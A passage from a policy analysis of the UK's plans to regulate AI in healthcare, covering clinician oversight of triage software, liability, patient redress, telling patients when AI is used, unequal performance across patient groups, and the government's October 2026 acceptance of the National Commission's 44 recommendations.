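These were written cases, and staff in a real emergency department have more chances to correct a mistake. A nurse may repeat the woman's observations after an hour, or her daughter may insist that something is wrong. But real staff are also busier than the volunteers, so it isn't obvious which way the results would shift. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is consistent with the results from the written cases.

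The standard model improved diagnoses, so this is not a good reason to abandon AI. But a hospital that lists "a clinician reviews the result" as its main risk control is relying on a check that often fails. This also complicates legal liability, because the nurse in the example has a better defence if many competent nurses would have accepted the low rating, although a mistake that many nurses would make can still be careless.

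The Commission's proposal on human factors, meaning how people use a tool in practice, deals with this more directly. The Commission wants the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on considering human factors when they develop, design and test software. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, supported the idea in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). For the triage tool, such guidance might lead the company to display "lactate not received" instead of a rating. The company could also remove a result during testing to see whether tired nurses notice at the end of a shift.

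The same body has begun investigating voice tools in hospitals. Its findings may provide better evidence than experiments can of how staff check AI output in ordinary work.

### Who should carry the burden

Clinicians fear being blamed for software they can't inspect. The nurse could not have known that a laboratory code had changed, and double-checking every patient would have used up most of the time the tool was meant to save. The Commission recognises this worry, which is partly why it wants the employer and the company to put their promises in writing.

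Manufacturers reply that they don't control hospitals. The triage company may have sold a tool that worked well, and no testing beforehand would have revealed a records project two years later. On the industry's behalf, techUK asked for clearer liability and shared responsibility. That request is fair from a company that warns its customers and helps them test, but less persuasive from one that keeps its product's weak points confidential and expects the hospital to manage them.

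Each duty should go to whoever can do most about the risk. The company decides how its software handles missing data, so it should answer for that decision. The hospital decides when to change its records, so it should arrange the test. The nurse makes one decision about one patient, using the information on the screen, and should be responsible for little more than that. The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly argued that responsibility for preventing harm should sit with those best able to prevent it.

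Sharing a duty also risks each side assuming the other has done it. A clause such as "The hospital's clinical safety officer will check every Monday that all blood results are arriving" is therefore much better than "The parties will monitor the tool".

Small providers should not have to qualify as ready on their own. A large teaching hospital may have data scientists and a clinical safety team, while a GP practice may have only a practice manager with other duties. As an illustration, if each of England's more than 6,000 practices spent 40 hours assessing one product, the total would be at least 240,000 hours, or roughly 140 people working full time for a year. If 50 regional teams each spent 40 hours on the main assessment and each practice spent two hours on local checks, the total would be about 14,000 hours.

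Regional teams can't do everything. As ai@cam argues, the practices that develop on wards and in clinics influence how AI fits into care. An outsider may not know, for example, that a clinic's reception desk records every walk-in patient an hour late. If the rules ignore small providers' lack of staff, patients at well-resourced hospitals will get useful tools sooner than everyone else.

### Redress for patients

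The Commission recommended that DHSC convene healthcare organisations from England and the devolved authorities to make sure patients can get redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". This wording is close to the ordinary test for negligence. It would help the woman with sepsis if the hospital was careless, but it may not help a patient injured by the software when the company, the hospital and the staff all behaved reasonably.

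The government accepted this recommendation, so it has agreed to bring these organisations together. Acceptance alone doesn't give injured patients a new right to sue or a compensation fund to apply to. In a separate matter, Henrietta Hughes said on 3 December 2026, in the Patient Safety Commissioner's *Government's long-awaited response on redress a missed opportunity* (2026), that thousands of people harmed by the drug valproate and by pelvic mesh still had no decision or firm timetable on redress.

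The group could consider compensation without proof of fault. The UK already makes a fixed payment to people severely disabled by certain vaccines. A fund for AI injuries could spare patients years in court, and it would give companies a reason to improve if those whose products caused more harm paid more into it. Patients would still have to prove that the software caused the injury, which is often the hardest part with sepsis because the disease can kill or disable people who receive excellent care.

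An easier step would be for the hospital to preserve the evidence by recording the data the tool received, the version that was running, the rating it gave and what the nurse did next. Without that record, the woman's lawyers might never learn that the lactate result was missing, and the hospital might not find out before the next patient arrived.

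## Telling patients when AI is used, and checking that it works for everyone

The woman who lost her leg could have gone home without learning that software had rated her low risk, because device law doesn't require a hospital to tell patients about such a tool. The Commission recommended what the MHRA calls a "new expectation to be informed", and said health equity should count as part of a device's safety and performance. Both ideas draw on its research with the public.

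### What the public told the Commission

The largest source, the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), reports a survey of 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff. Among the public, 54% supported using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, and 33% did not. Support for using it in administrative work was 66%. Among staff, 80% supported using AI for patient care.

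The researchers told half the respondents that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that they would not. Among those told there would be a check, 50% were happy for AI to choose their medicine or treatment and 35% were not. Support was markedly lower among those told there would be no check, especially for diagnosis and treatment. Respondents also chose between pairs of priorities. 72% preferred having plenty of evidence that a tool works to getting it quickly, and 70% preferred a human check to the fastest possible test results. Respondents could not choose both, so these questions exaggerate the conflict between the priorities.

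A second Health Foundation poll, in December 2025, covered 2,214 adults from a panel recruited through randomly chosen addresses, a sounder method than an ordinary online panel. Over a quarter didn't know where the NHS uses AI. Respondents found AI least acceptable for deciding which patients to see first, which is what the sepsis tool did.

These surveys account for 12,241 of the "more than 12,000" people cited by the MHRA. Most of them answered an annual survey that began two months before the Commission existed. That survey is good evidence of public attitudes, but its respondents were not commenting on the Commission's proposals.

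To get more considered views, the Health Foundation and the research company Ipsos recruited 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Over three workshops, the participants heard from experts and debated real uses of AI. They generally expected a tool to do at least as well as the relevant clinician would with enough time, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. They accepted lighter rules for administrative tasks. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise as UK-wide, though none of the three places is in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

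In March 2026 National Voices, the coalition of health charities, held online workshops with groups that consultations often miss: 11 people aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They discussed a note-taking tool, a triage and booking system and a diagnostic tool. All three groups wanted plain explanations, a person to talk to and a way to opt out where needed. The carers feared a two-tier service that would leave people who struggle with digital systems worse off, and the people with a learning disability wanted firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions.

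These workshops were small, and because they were online, they probably missed the people with the worst access to technology. None of the groups was chosen by ethnicity or first language, although both can affect how well AI works for a patient.

### Where the findings conflict

Polls differ on whether most people support AI in clinical decisions, so ministers should be wary of claiming a settled majority. A separate survey of 2,093 adults, King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), found that 37% supported it and 38% opposed it, compared with 54% support in the Health Foundation's survey. Part of the gap may arise because King's offered a neutral answer, which 23% chose, while at most 13% of the Health Foundation's respondents neither supported nor opposed it. But even among people who took a side, support was 62% in the Health Foundation's survey and 49% in King's.

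The findings also conflict on whether a tool's results must be explainable. Workshop participants put accuracy first, but the Health Foundation's respondents split 50–50 when they had to choose between the most accurate tools and tools whose results someone can explain. The National Voices groups cared more about who would be held responsible for harm than about a technical explanation.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to bring acceptance either. In the King's College London survey, 88% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 49% of the younger group opposed AI in clinical decisions, compared with 36% of the older group, so the NHS can't rely on opposition fading as people who grew up with the technology replace older patients.

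### Telling, asking and letting people refuse

A GP who uses software to write up consultations gives notice by telling the patient that it is running, and obtains consent by waiting for the patient to agree before turning it on. The patient has a way to refuse if the GP is willing to type the notes instead. A surgery that only puts up a poster about the software in its waiting room has given notice but not obtained consent, and a patient who dislikes the idea may not know whether they can refuse.

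People often conflate telling patients about AI with letting them refuse it. King's College London found that between 58% and 63% of people, depending on the use, said the NHS should tell them in advance about AI use and let them opt out. That figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how many would be content just to be told.

The Commission recommended telling patients when AI is used, which is less than the National Voices groups asked for. In September the MHRA described the recommendation as a "proportionate approach to keep patients informed", and its announcement did not mention consent or refusal.

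Existing law covers parts of all three. Patients must consent to treatment, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to tell them about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it. It is unclear whether the use of AI could meet that test, but a patient's lawyer could cite the polls as evidence that people care about it.

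When software alone makes a significant decision about someone, data protection law requires the organisation to tell them, let them contest the decision and have a person look at it. The hospital in the sepsis case would say that the law didn't require this because a nurse made the decision, even though the nurse only accepted the software's rating. In England, patients can stop the NHS from using their confidential information for research and planning, but this doesn't let them refuse software in their own care.

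A general right to refuse AI would be hard to deliver. If a patient refuses a note-taking tool, the GP loses a few minutes. A patient who refuses AI on a scan needs a radiologist to read it without the software, perhaps after a longer wait, and nobody can easily opt out of the system that plans the hospital's rotas. Refusals could also make the evidence less balanced. Women were more likely than men to oppose clinical AI in the King's survey (46% against 30%), so if they also opted out more often, hospitals would have fewer results for checking how well the tools work for women.

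It is probably best to notify patients widely when AI is used, give them the option to refuse it wherever staff can provide the same care without it, and ask for their consent where it adds a risk they would want to weigh.

### Whether patients would read the notices

A patient with a broken wrist might encounter AI that books the appointment, sharpens the X-ray, flags the fracture, writes up the consultation, suggests the clinical codes and drafts the letter. If each use required a separate notice, patients would soon ignore the notices, as people ignore cookie banners. Staff would also spend time on explanations that they could spend on treatment.

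Supporters of notice can reply that patients asked for it and can't tell for themselves whether AI is being used. According to King's College London, the public guessed on average that 39% of GPs use AI for clinical decisions, when the figure in a 2025 survey was 8%. Americans may instead underestimate its use. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares a survey in which 16% of adults said a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care with another in which 81% of doctors said they used it in their practices. These figures measure different things, since a doctor may use AI for only a few patients, but the gap is still wide.

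Telling patients when AI is used also gives them a reason to check for mistakes, such as a summary that omits their penicillin allergy.

Neither side needs a notice for every tool. A hospital could tell patients in person when software records their conversation or influences their diagnosis, treatment or place in the queue, and list everything else on its website. The patient with the broken wrist would be told about the fracture software and the note-taking tool. The software that sharpens the X-ray is a borderline case because it could change what the radiologist sees. In an emergency, staff could tell patients afterwards.

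The polls don't fully support such a line. The Health Foundation found that people want notice most for higher-risk uses, but in the King's survey the share who wanted it barely changed across four uses. Unless those four carried similar risks, people may distinguish between them less than the word "proportionate" suggests.

The content of the notice matters too. *How much do I need to know about AI in the NHS?* (Clark, Kim and Macaskill, 2026) reports on a discussion among 50 people from the NHS, industry, research and charities. One participant didn't want a technical education, only enough information to avoid "filling the gaps with fear, confusion, or the worst headline". The group wanted research on which messages work for different communities. Hospitals should do this research before they print leaflets.

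### A good average that hides a failure

Telling patients that AI is being used doesn't protect them from a tool that works badly for people like them. Suppose pharmacies use software to check photographs of moles and other marks for skin cancer. In this invented example, a company tests the software on 10,000 people, 400 of whom have cancer.

| Group | People tested | Cancers | Cancers found | Correct results overall |
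|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 9,000 | 380 | 361 (95%) | 90.2% |
| Darker skin | 1,000 | 20 | 12 (60%) | 89.4% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 400 | 373 (93%) | 90.1% |

The software finds 93% of all cancers but misses eight of the 20 cancers in people with darker skin. Even splitting the overall accuracy by group would not reveal the problem, because most people don't have cancer and the software is equally good at clearing healthy people in both groups. A regulator therefore has to ask for the share of cancers found and the share of false alarms in each group.

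As with the chest X-ray tool, small groups make these figures uncertain. The darker-skin group had only 20 cancers, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The company would need about 73 cancers in that group to measure a true rate of 95% to within five points.

The regulator could also ask how often the software rejects a photograph as unreadable in each group. It could ask for results for combinations of groups, such as older women with darker skin, though these groups quickly become very small. Once a tool is in use, hospitals and pharmacies often lack the data to calculate these figures. Participants in the discussion described by Clark and colleagues suggested software that spots missing details in a patient's record and prompts the patient to fill them in.

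Suppose the company does all this, and it turns out that without the software pharmacists would find 80% of cancers in lighter skin and 50% in darker skin. The software then helps both groups but widens the gap between them from 30 points to 35. This meets the workshop participants' principle that AI should not result in worse care for any group. But it falls short of a harder aim that Denniston and Hughes set in the foreword to the Commission's final report, published by the MHRA, which is to do whatever they can to make AI reduce inequality gaps. Banning the software would lead to more deaths in both groups, so it would be better to allow it but require the company to collect more images of darker skin by a fixed date.

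### Unequal results from a product on sale

Real products show such differences too. *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm in Interpreting Negative Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Studies* (Nguyen et al., 2024) tested an FDA-authorised commercial AI product on past breast scans from 4,855 American women without cancer. The odds of a false alarm were about 50% higher for Black women than for white women, and about 30% lower for Asian women. They were also nearly twice as high for women in their seventies as for those in their fifties.

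More false alarms can mean more worry and unnecessary tests, though radiologists might have dismissed many of them. All the scans were negative, so the study can't show whether the software also missed more cancers in some groups. The women came from a single American centre, so a British hospital would need its own figures.

Some tools that could treat patients unequally aren't covered by medical device law. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the gender in the records of 617 people receiving social care in London and had language models summarise both versions. An early version of Google's Gemma model described men's health problems in stronger terms than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Summaries like these could affect how much care someone gets. If the Commission's equity proposal applies only to medical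 devices, makers of unregulated summarising tools won't have to run this test.

### Giving the figures to people who can use them

The Commission also wants better information for the people who use a device, who are often best placed to prevent harm. A pharmacist who knows that the software found only 12 of 20 cancers in darker skin can refer a worrying mole whatever the software's result. A patient told only that "AI is used here" can do much less. In 2025 the government accepted a related proposal that manufacturers explain how far users can interpret and question a product's outputs, as Merron's letter records.

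Pharmacists should pass the warning on to the patients it affects. The conversation will sometimes be uncomfortable, but that figure matters more to a patient with darker skin than any general notice does.

The Commission's proposal on public involvement could give patients influence before a hospital buys an AI tool. The hospital could put patients on the committee that chooses and suspends AI products, pay them for their time and show them each product's results for different patient groups. Asking for their views on the wording of a leaflet after the contract is signed would not give them that influence.

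### What is specific so far

The proposals on notice, involvement and equity are general. In its September announcement, the MHRA did not specify which uses patients would have to be told about, who would tell them or what would happen to a hospital that didn't. An "expectation" is also weaker than a legal right. The proposal for searchable safety information on each device is more specific, because the MHRA's profiles for medicines already provide a model.

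The government accepted all of these recommendations in October. The MHRA wrote that implementation would be coordinated across the UK and published explainers on what the recommendations "could mean in practice" for each group. The roadmap due by spring 2027 could make the general promises specific by listing the uses of AI that patients must be told about and setting the minimum evidence for each group of patients.

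The duties already in force are more useful to a hospital today. The government believes manufacturers' general safety duty already covers bias. Public bodies in Great Britain must also consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force breached this duty because it never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased. An NHS trust that buys the skin cancer software without asking for results by skin tone could face the same argument.

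## What acceptance commits the government to, and by when

The government accepted the Commission's recommendations in a policy paper, and some of its commitments are much more precise than others. They give patients and companies a weaker guarantee than the equality duty applied in the *Bridges* case, which already binds NHS trusts and which a patient can go to court over.

### A reply in 26 days

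The government replied on 6 October 2026, 26 days after the Commission published its report. According to the MHRA, the 42-page response accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out an initial next step for each. Ministers could reply this quickly because officials had worked alongside the commissioners for a year, but the short turnaround left little time to work out what the reforms would cost hospitals or the regulator.

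GOV.UK lists the MHRA as the response's only publisher, although the Commission addressed many of its recommendations to DHSC and the devolved health departments. This may only reflect which agency put the document online. But a device regulator can't commit hospitals to anything, so another body will have to take responsibility for the promises about hospitals.

The response has ten priority areas. (The MHRA's press release first counted nine, and the agency corrected it the same day.) The commitments that the MHRA publicised in that release cover eight subjects:

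- managing changes to devices
- qualification and classification
- staged authorisation
- monitoring devices in use
- telling patients when AI is used in their care
- patient involvement in decisions
- redress
- sharing the benefits fairly, including with underserved groups

These eight come from the press release, not from the response's own list, and may not match the ten priority areas one for one.

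### Whether anyone could enforce it

A company can't yet rely on any of these commitments. Even if the maker of the Leeds stroke tool told its approved body that ministers had accepted staged authorisation, the body would still have to apply the 2002 Regulations.

English courts sometimes hold public bodies to their promises under a principle called legitimate expectation. The promise must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and a promise to explore something would hardly meet that test. A promise to consult is stronger. In 2007 Greenpeace won a High Court case because the government had promised the "fullest public consultation" on new nuclear power stations and then ran a poor one. Ministers consulted again and still backed nuclear power in 2008.

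Acceptance doesn't bind later ministers either. GOV.UK already labels an earlier reply on medical AI, from March 2025, as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The present ministers could drop a commitment by explaining why, and the damage would be mainly political. It may be fairly serious, because they accepted every recommendation in public and promised regular progress updates.

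### The dates

The table sets the dated promises against what the government and the MHRA had done by early December.

| When | Promise | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2026 | Open AI Airlock Phase 3 to applicants | Done |
| November 2026 | Select the first Airlock participants | No names published |
| By December 2026 | Issue draft guidance on managing changes | Apparently not published |
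| 2027 | Consult on qualification and classification | Not yet due |
| By spring 2027 | Publish a roadmap for all 44 recommendations | Not yet due |
| After the roadmap | Publish regular progress updates | Not yet due |

The MHRA has clearly kept only one promise so far, and it did so on the day of the announcement. That isn't yet a bad record, since the draft guidance will be on schedule if it is published by the end of December. Companies will be able to comment on the draft and plan around it, but the MHRA could change it before the final version.

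Two of the dates are vague. The MHRA wrote that it would "begin next year by consulting" on classification, which could mean in January or later in 2027. "Spring" is also flexible. In June, techUK expected the Commission's recommendations "in the summer", and they appeared on 10 September.

A more important date, for the regulatory framework itself, has already slipped, or at least changed its meaning. When the MHRA launched the Commission, it described a new framework for AI in healthcare "to be published in 2026". So far the public has only a set of recommendations and a promise to implement them. The framework will come in parts from 2027.

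The roadmap matters more than any other item in the table because it will set out timelines and responsibilities. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) quotes Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, who said the government was already "setting out a clear plan and oversight structure". For most of the 44 recommendations, however, the public will have to wait until spring for the details a plan normally includes, such as who will do what and when.

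The MHRA has done related work since October. It published a strategy to 2030, according to RAPS's *MHRA announces strategy to streamline regulation in the AI era*. The strategy includes a new MHRA Centre for AI and Digital Health and better tracing of devices, according to a government release reposted as *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). The agency has also formed partnerships with NHS London and a large Manchester hospital trust. It could test the reforms there, but the partnerships don't fulfil any of the dated promises.

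### From "issue" to "work with partners"

The verbs in the announcement are a better guide to how firm each promise is than the word "accepted", which applies to all 44 recommendations.

The firmest commitment is that the MHRA will issue guidance on changes. It will write the guidance itself, without waiting for Parliament or a hospital, and anyone can check on 1 January whether it has done so. The promise to publish a roadmap is almost as firm, although it depends on several departments agreeing on who does what.

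The word "consult" commits the MHRA only to asking for views on classification. The agency could consult for three months, receive hundreds of conflicting replies and keep the current classes. A serious consultation would set out a preferred option and estimate how many products it would affect, which would give companies and patient groups something specific to respond to.

The government promised only to "explore" staged authorisation and gave no date in its announcement. It could keep that promise with a few meetings and a short paper. Some caution is reasonable while so much of the design is unsettled, because a fixed launch date might push officials into lenient rules. But the government could still have set a date for publishing a proposal.

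The commitments to patients are the most loosely worded. The government will "work with partners" to strengthen patients' involvement in decisions, improve their access to redress and share the benefits of AI fairly, so each partner could blame the others if none of this happens. Robinson reports that Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, welcomed a commitment to ensure "clear routes to redress". Improving access is a weaker promise, because ministers could meet it with a better complaints leaflet without making clear where the woman with sepsis should take her claim or who has to answer it.

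### Guidance, regulations or a new Act

The MHRA can publish guidance without asking Parliament, so reforms that need only guidance could happen first. Guidance can have a large effect, as July's document on note-taking tools shows, but it can't impose a new duty or move a product into a higher class.

Ministers need regulations for that. The MHRA's June 2022 *Government response to consultation on the future regulation of medical devices* states that the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 lets ministers amend the 2002 Regulations. They must consult first, and both Houses of Parliament normally have to approve the new regulations. The table below is an inference from each body's current powers.

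| Reform | Possible under existing powers | Would need new law | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Clearer advice on borderline products | Moving products to a higher class | Approved bodies, which would have more products to assess |
| Changes to devices | Advice on which changes are significant | Formal status for change plans | Approved bodies |
| Staged authorisation | Small pilots | A general provisional permission | Host hospitals |
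| Monitoring | Advice on what to measure | A duty to report more often | Hospitals, which hold the patients' results |
| Fines | The 2021 Act's unused scheme | Larger fines or a lower standard of proof | Tribunals, on appeal |
| AI readiness and contracts | A toolkit and standard terms | Nothing, unless ministers make them compulsory | DHSC, devolved departments and NHS bodies |
| Telling patients | NHS policy | A legal right to be told | NHS bodies and professional regulators |
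| Redress | Meetings and advice | A compensation scheme, probably | DHSC and devolved departments |

Most of the reforms could start without new law, but in a weaker form. Companies that already monitor their products carefully would probably follow new advice on what to measure, but those that rely on complaints to find problems could ignore it until regulations made it compulsory.

Recent history suggests that regulations will take years. The government consulted on reforming device law in 2021. It made new rules on monitoring devices after sale in 2024, which took effect in June 2025, according to the MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations*. The rules on what companies must do before sale have taken longer. In August 2025 the MHRA planned to publish draft legislation later that year, but the draft did not appear until May 2026. The part on access to the British market should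 take effect around six months after the regulations pass, according to Trotter and Read, in *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*. Latham & Watkins expects it to take effect in June 2027, nearly six years after the consultation.

If reforming classification took only as long as the surveillance rules did, a consultation in 2027 would lead to a law taking effect in about 2031. In its strategy, the MHRA aims to deliver a global standard for regulating medical technology and AI by 2030, so it would have to work faster than it did on the surveillance rules. It may be able to, because the 2021 consultation covered almost every kind of device and a narrower reform should be quicker to draft.

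Parliament may also make device law easier to change. On 1 September 2026, nine days before the Commission reported, the government tabled three amendments to its Health Bill that affect the MHRA. One would let device law follow updated technical standards automatically, and would let minor changes become law unless Parliament objects. This would help with a revised standard for testing software, for example, but would be much harder to justify for moving hundreds of products into a higher class. The government says significant reforms would still get full public consultation.

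Another amendment would give the MHRA clearer powers to share information with other British public bodies and trusted foreign regulators. That could help it spot faults that American hospitals have already found. The amendment wouldn't by itself create the public safety database the Commission wants.

The third amendment could change the system most. It would provide the legal basis for requiring an MHRA licence for devices that reach the British market by the domestic route. Higher-risk devices on that route now need a certificate from an approved body instead. Staged authorisation would fit well with licensing, because the MHRA could attach limits and an expiry date to a licence. However, under the draft regulations of May 2026, approved bodies would approve change plans. A company could spend 2027 learning what its approved body wants from a plan, then have to satisfy the MHRA instead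 a few years later.

The licensing amendment changes nothing immediately. The government would still have to design the regime, consult on it and assess its impact, and the UKCA system would stay in place in the meantime.

Under the draft regulations, devices approved in the United States, Canada or Australia could get a quicker route into Britain, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. The MHRA could add conditions or monitoring requirements to these devices where reasonable, so it could ask an American company for the regular performance reports that the Commission recommended. If only products assessed in Britain needed these reports, companies would have a good reason to seek approval abroad first.

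### Four health services and two sets of device rules

The Health Research Authority says the response sets out a "UK-wide approach to implementation". This will be easier for recommendations that change device law, which Westminster controls, than for those that depend on health services, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own.

Even device law differs within the UK, because Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. A provisional permission from the MHRA might let a hospital in Leeds use the stroke tool, but a hospital in Belfast would still need a CE-marked version. A therapy chatbot in Class I in Great Britain could need an outside assessment before its maker can sell it in Northern Ireland, because the EU places more software in Class IIa. British reforms would narrow this gap if they followed the EU's approach, but widen it if they were designed to be quicker or lighter.

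The UK government can require action from hospitals only in England. It can write an AI readiness toolkit and offer it to the Scottish and Welsh governments, but it can't order a Scottish health board to use it. Care inspection is also separate, as the CQC covers only England. A patient in Carlisle might be told that software helped set their place in the queue, while a patient with the same symptoms across the border in Dumfries is not.

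The devolved governments have good reasons to use a common toolkit anyway. A company selling the same triage tool to all four health services would otherwise have to complete four sets of paperwork, and might leave the smaller nations until last. Wales and Northern Ireland would also have to find specialists to write documents that DHSC was already writing. A shared core with short national additions would avoid most of this. The Commission had a working group for the devolved nations, so officials at least already have a forum for agreeing on one.

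NHS England would be the obvious body to turn the recommendations into instructions for hospitals, but ministers are abolishing it. If the roadmap gives NHS England a task, it should also name the DHSC team that will take it over.

### What became of the last accepted recommendations

The government has accepted a similar list before. The Regulatory Horizons Council made 15 recommendations on medical AI in late 2022. Ministers replied more than two years later, in March 2025, when Merron accepted ten and accepted the other five "in principle". The table tracks six of the 15.

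| The Council's recommendation | Answer in March 2025 | What had followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term funding for the MHRA's work on AI | In principle | Three years of funding for AI Airlock |
| Earlier access, with more evidence gathered after launch | Accepted | An evaluation of an early access pilot, then a promise to explore staged authorisation |
| Joint standards for monitoring after sale | Accepted | Surveillance rules for all devices, and plans to test methods for AI in the Airlock |
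| Hospital contracts that cover monitoring and a fallback | In principle | A similar recommendation from the Commission |
| A public register showing each product's intended purpose | In principle | A recommendation from the Commission for searchable safety information |
| More use of trusted foreign regulators' decisions | Accepted | A route for this in the draft regulations |

The surveillance rules are the most solid result in the table, but ministers made them in 2024, before accepting the recommendation. Work on foreign approvals had also begun earlier. Where the Council asked for something that depended on hospitals, a different body recommended the same idea 18 months later.

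Early access is the most discouraging example. Ministers accepted it outright in 2025 and cited a pilot, the Innovative Devices Access Pathway, as evidence of progress. In October 2026 they accepted it again and promised to explore it. The Commission's version is more detailed and includes a role for AI-ready hospitals, which is some progress, but a company that planned around the first acceptance would still be waiting for a general pathway.

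Merron also asked officials to discuss with the Council a formal review of generative AI in healthcare. Six months later the MHRA set up the Commission, which examined much of what that review would have covered and was asked for recommendations of its own.

Based on this record, the draft guidance on changes is the most likely to appear roughly on time. The MHRA has worked on change plans for years, controls the document and has used the Airlock to test some of the ideas. The readiness toolkit and the work on redress are less likely to be on time because they need money or agreement from bodies that the MHRA doesn't run.

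The 2025 reply was more candid in one respect, because it used "in principle" to mark the recommendations that ministers doubted or couldn't deliver. For example, Merron wrote of the public register recommendation that the MHRA was "unable to implement it in full at this time". The 2026 response accepts every recommendation in full, so readers have to look for ministers' doubts in the next steps.

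### Who welcomed it

Most of the published praise for the acceptance comes from people who had a part in it. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that Alastair Denniston, who chaired the Commission, was "delighted" and said the government had listened to the patients, clinicians and members of the public who shaped the recommendations. Tallon, whose agency would gain powers and work from the Commission's report, called it a "clear and ambitious blueprint". Both know the subject very well, but neither was likely to criticise the response on the day it appeared.

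Matt Westmore, chief executive of the Health Research Authority, also welcomed it and said the arrangements for regulation and research should stay "clear, proportionate and connected", which will matter most for staged authorisation.

Trade bodies and law firms have said less about the acceptance than about the evidence and recommendations that led to it. By early December, neither techUK nor ABHI appeared to have published a detailed assessment of the response. In June, techUK wrote that industry's priorities were "well represented" in the Commission's evidence. That is encouraging for its members, who sell technology to the NHS, but perhaps less so for patients who wanted tighter rules.

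ABHI, whose members make medical devices, told the MHRA before the report that companies which skimp on compliance put careful competitors at a commercial disadvantage. It wants clearer rules and more visible enforcement. The argument is right, though it is also self-interested, since ABHI's larger members can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can.

Software suppliers mostly gave their views in September. Ciaron Hoye of OneAdvanced, a software company, called the recommendations an "important step forward" and praised the emphasis on monitoring and human oversight, according to Healthcare Management. It is easy for suppliers to support monitoring when no one has said how much of it they must pay for. The consultation on classification will be a better test of industry opinion, because some companies will learn that their products could move up a class.

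Before the final report, the law firm Browne Jacobson predicted that reform would have "real consequences for healthcare providers, insurers, and indemnifiers alike". Law firms have some reason to stress such consequences, since they earn money advising on them. The prediction is still plausible for hospitals, which would have to negotiate new contracts and complete readiness assessments. It may make sense for them to start both before the roadmap appears, because the work would be useful under almost any version of the reforms.

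### Staff and money

The Airlock is the part of the programme with a known budget. The Regulatory Horizons Council had asked for more than that. It wanted a long-term funding commitment that would let the MHRA create and run a whole framework for medical AI. Merron replied in 2025 that the government supported "appropriate funding" for the agency, but she did not commit to an amount. The Council had also asked for more regulators trained in AI, and she wrote that the MHRA was expanding its capacity "within existing resources".

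The MHRA now has a lot to do with those resources. In 2027 it is due to consult on classification, finish its guidance on changes and help produce the roadmap. If Parliament approves the draft regulations, the MHRA will also have to bring them into force. Meanwhile it will be running the Airlock, setting up its new centre and perhaps designing a licensing regime. Many of these tasks need the same small group of people who understand both device law and machine learning, and AI companies would like to hire them too.

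For a rough estimate of the cost, suppose the MHRA received a yearly performance report for each of 500 AI devices above Class I, and a specialist took two days to read each one. Reading them all would take 1,000 days a year. Inspecting the underlying data for 50 of the devices, at 20 days each, would take another 1,000. At 220 working days a year each, the work would need about nine people. At £90,000 each with overheads, they would cost around £820,000 a year, less than the Airlock's £1.2 million.

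Licensing would be far more expensive. If the MHRA received 100 applications a year for AI devices and each took 60 days to assess, it would need about 27 specialists, at a cost of nearly £2.5 million. These figures are all invented, and they cover only AI devices, which would be a small share of the products to license. The agency could recover much of the cost through fees, as approved bodies do now, but it would have to hire and train the assessors before the fees came in. It would also need to charge small companies less and find the missing income elsewhere.

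DHSC pays for most of the MHRA's device work, so the roadmap will be more believable if it comes with a budget from the department. If the department again asks the MHRA to do all this within existing resources, the agency will probably do the work with legal deadlines first. Reading performance reports and checking companies' data are easy to postpone because nobody outside the agency would notice for a long time.

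## Whether the UK is first: comparison with other countries' rules

Ministers have presented this programme as a way for Britain to lead the world, but no official source appears to have said that the UK is the first country with comprehensive rules for AI in healthcare.

### What officials and others have said

When the MHRA launched the Commission in September 2025, it said it wanted British patients to "safely benefit" from the latest technology first. A year later the MHRA said staged authorisation was designed to give UK patients "world-first access to promising new models". Both statements are about how soon patients get new products, and the second is only about staged authorisation, which is one part of the Commission's plan.

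The official wording on the rules themselves is more careful. The summary of the Call for Evidence, from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, describes an opportunity to become a "world-leading authority". In October 2026 the MHRA wrote that the government's response commits the UK to "developing a world-leading agile approach" to regulating AI devices. A country can be "world-leading" without being first, and "developing" implies that the approach isn't finished.

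Two press articles come closest to saying that the UK has the first comprehensive rules, but neither says so. An undated article in DESIblitz, a British Asian lifestyle magazine, said the Commission could make Britain "the first country to fully benefit" from advanced healthcare AI. In *UK sets up AI health commission to shape medical regulations by 2026* (2025), the investment news site Invezz expected a "comprehensive set of standards" for AI medical devices by 2026. A reader could easily combine the two statements. The standards that Invezz expected have not appeared.

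### What would count as first

A country could be the first to announce comprehensive rules, to pass them into law or to enforce them. The UK is too late to be the first to announce them, unless "comprehensive" is defined very strictly. In October 2021 Singapore published guidelines on AI in healthcare that covered both the companies that develop it and the hospitals that use it. The guidelines set out good practice and weren't legally binding, but the UK's accepted recommendations aren't binding either.

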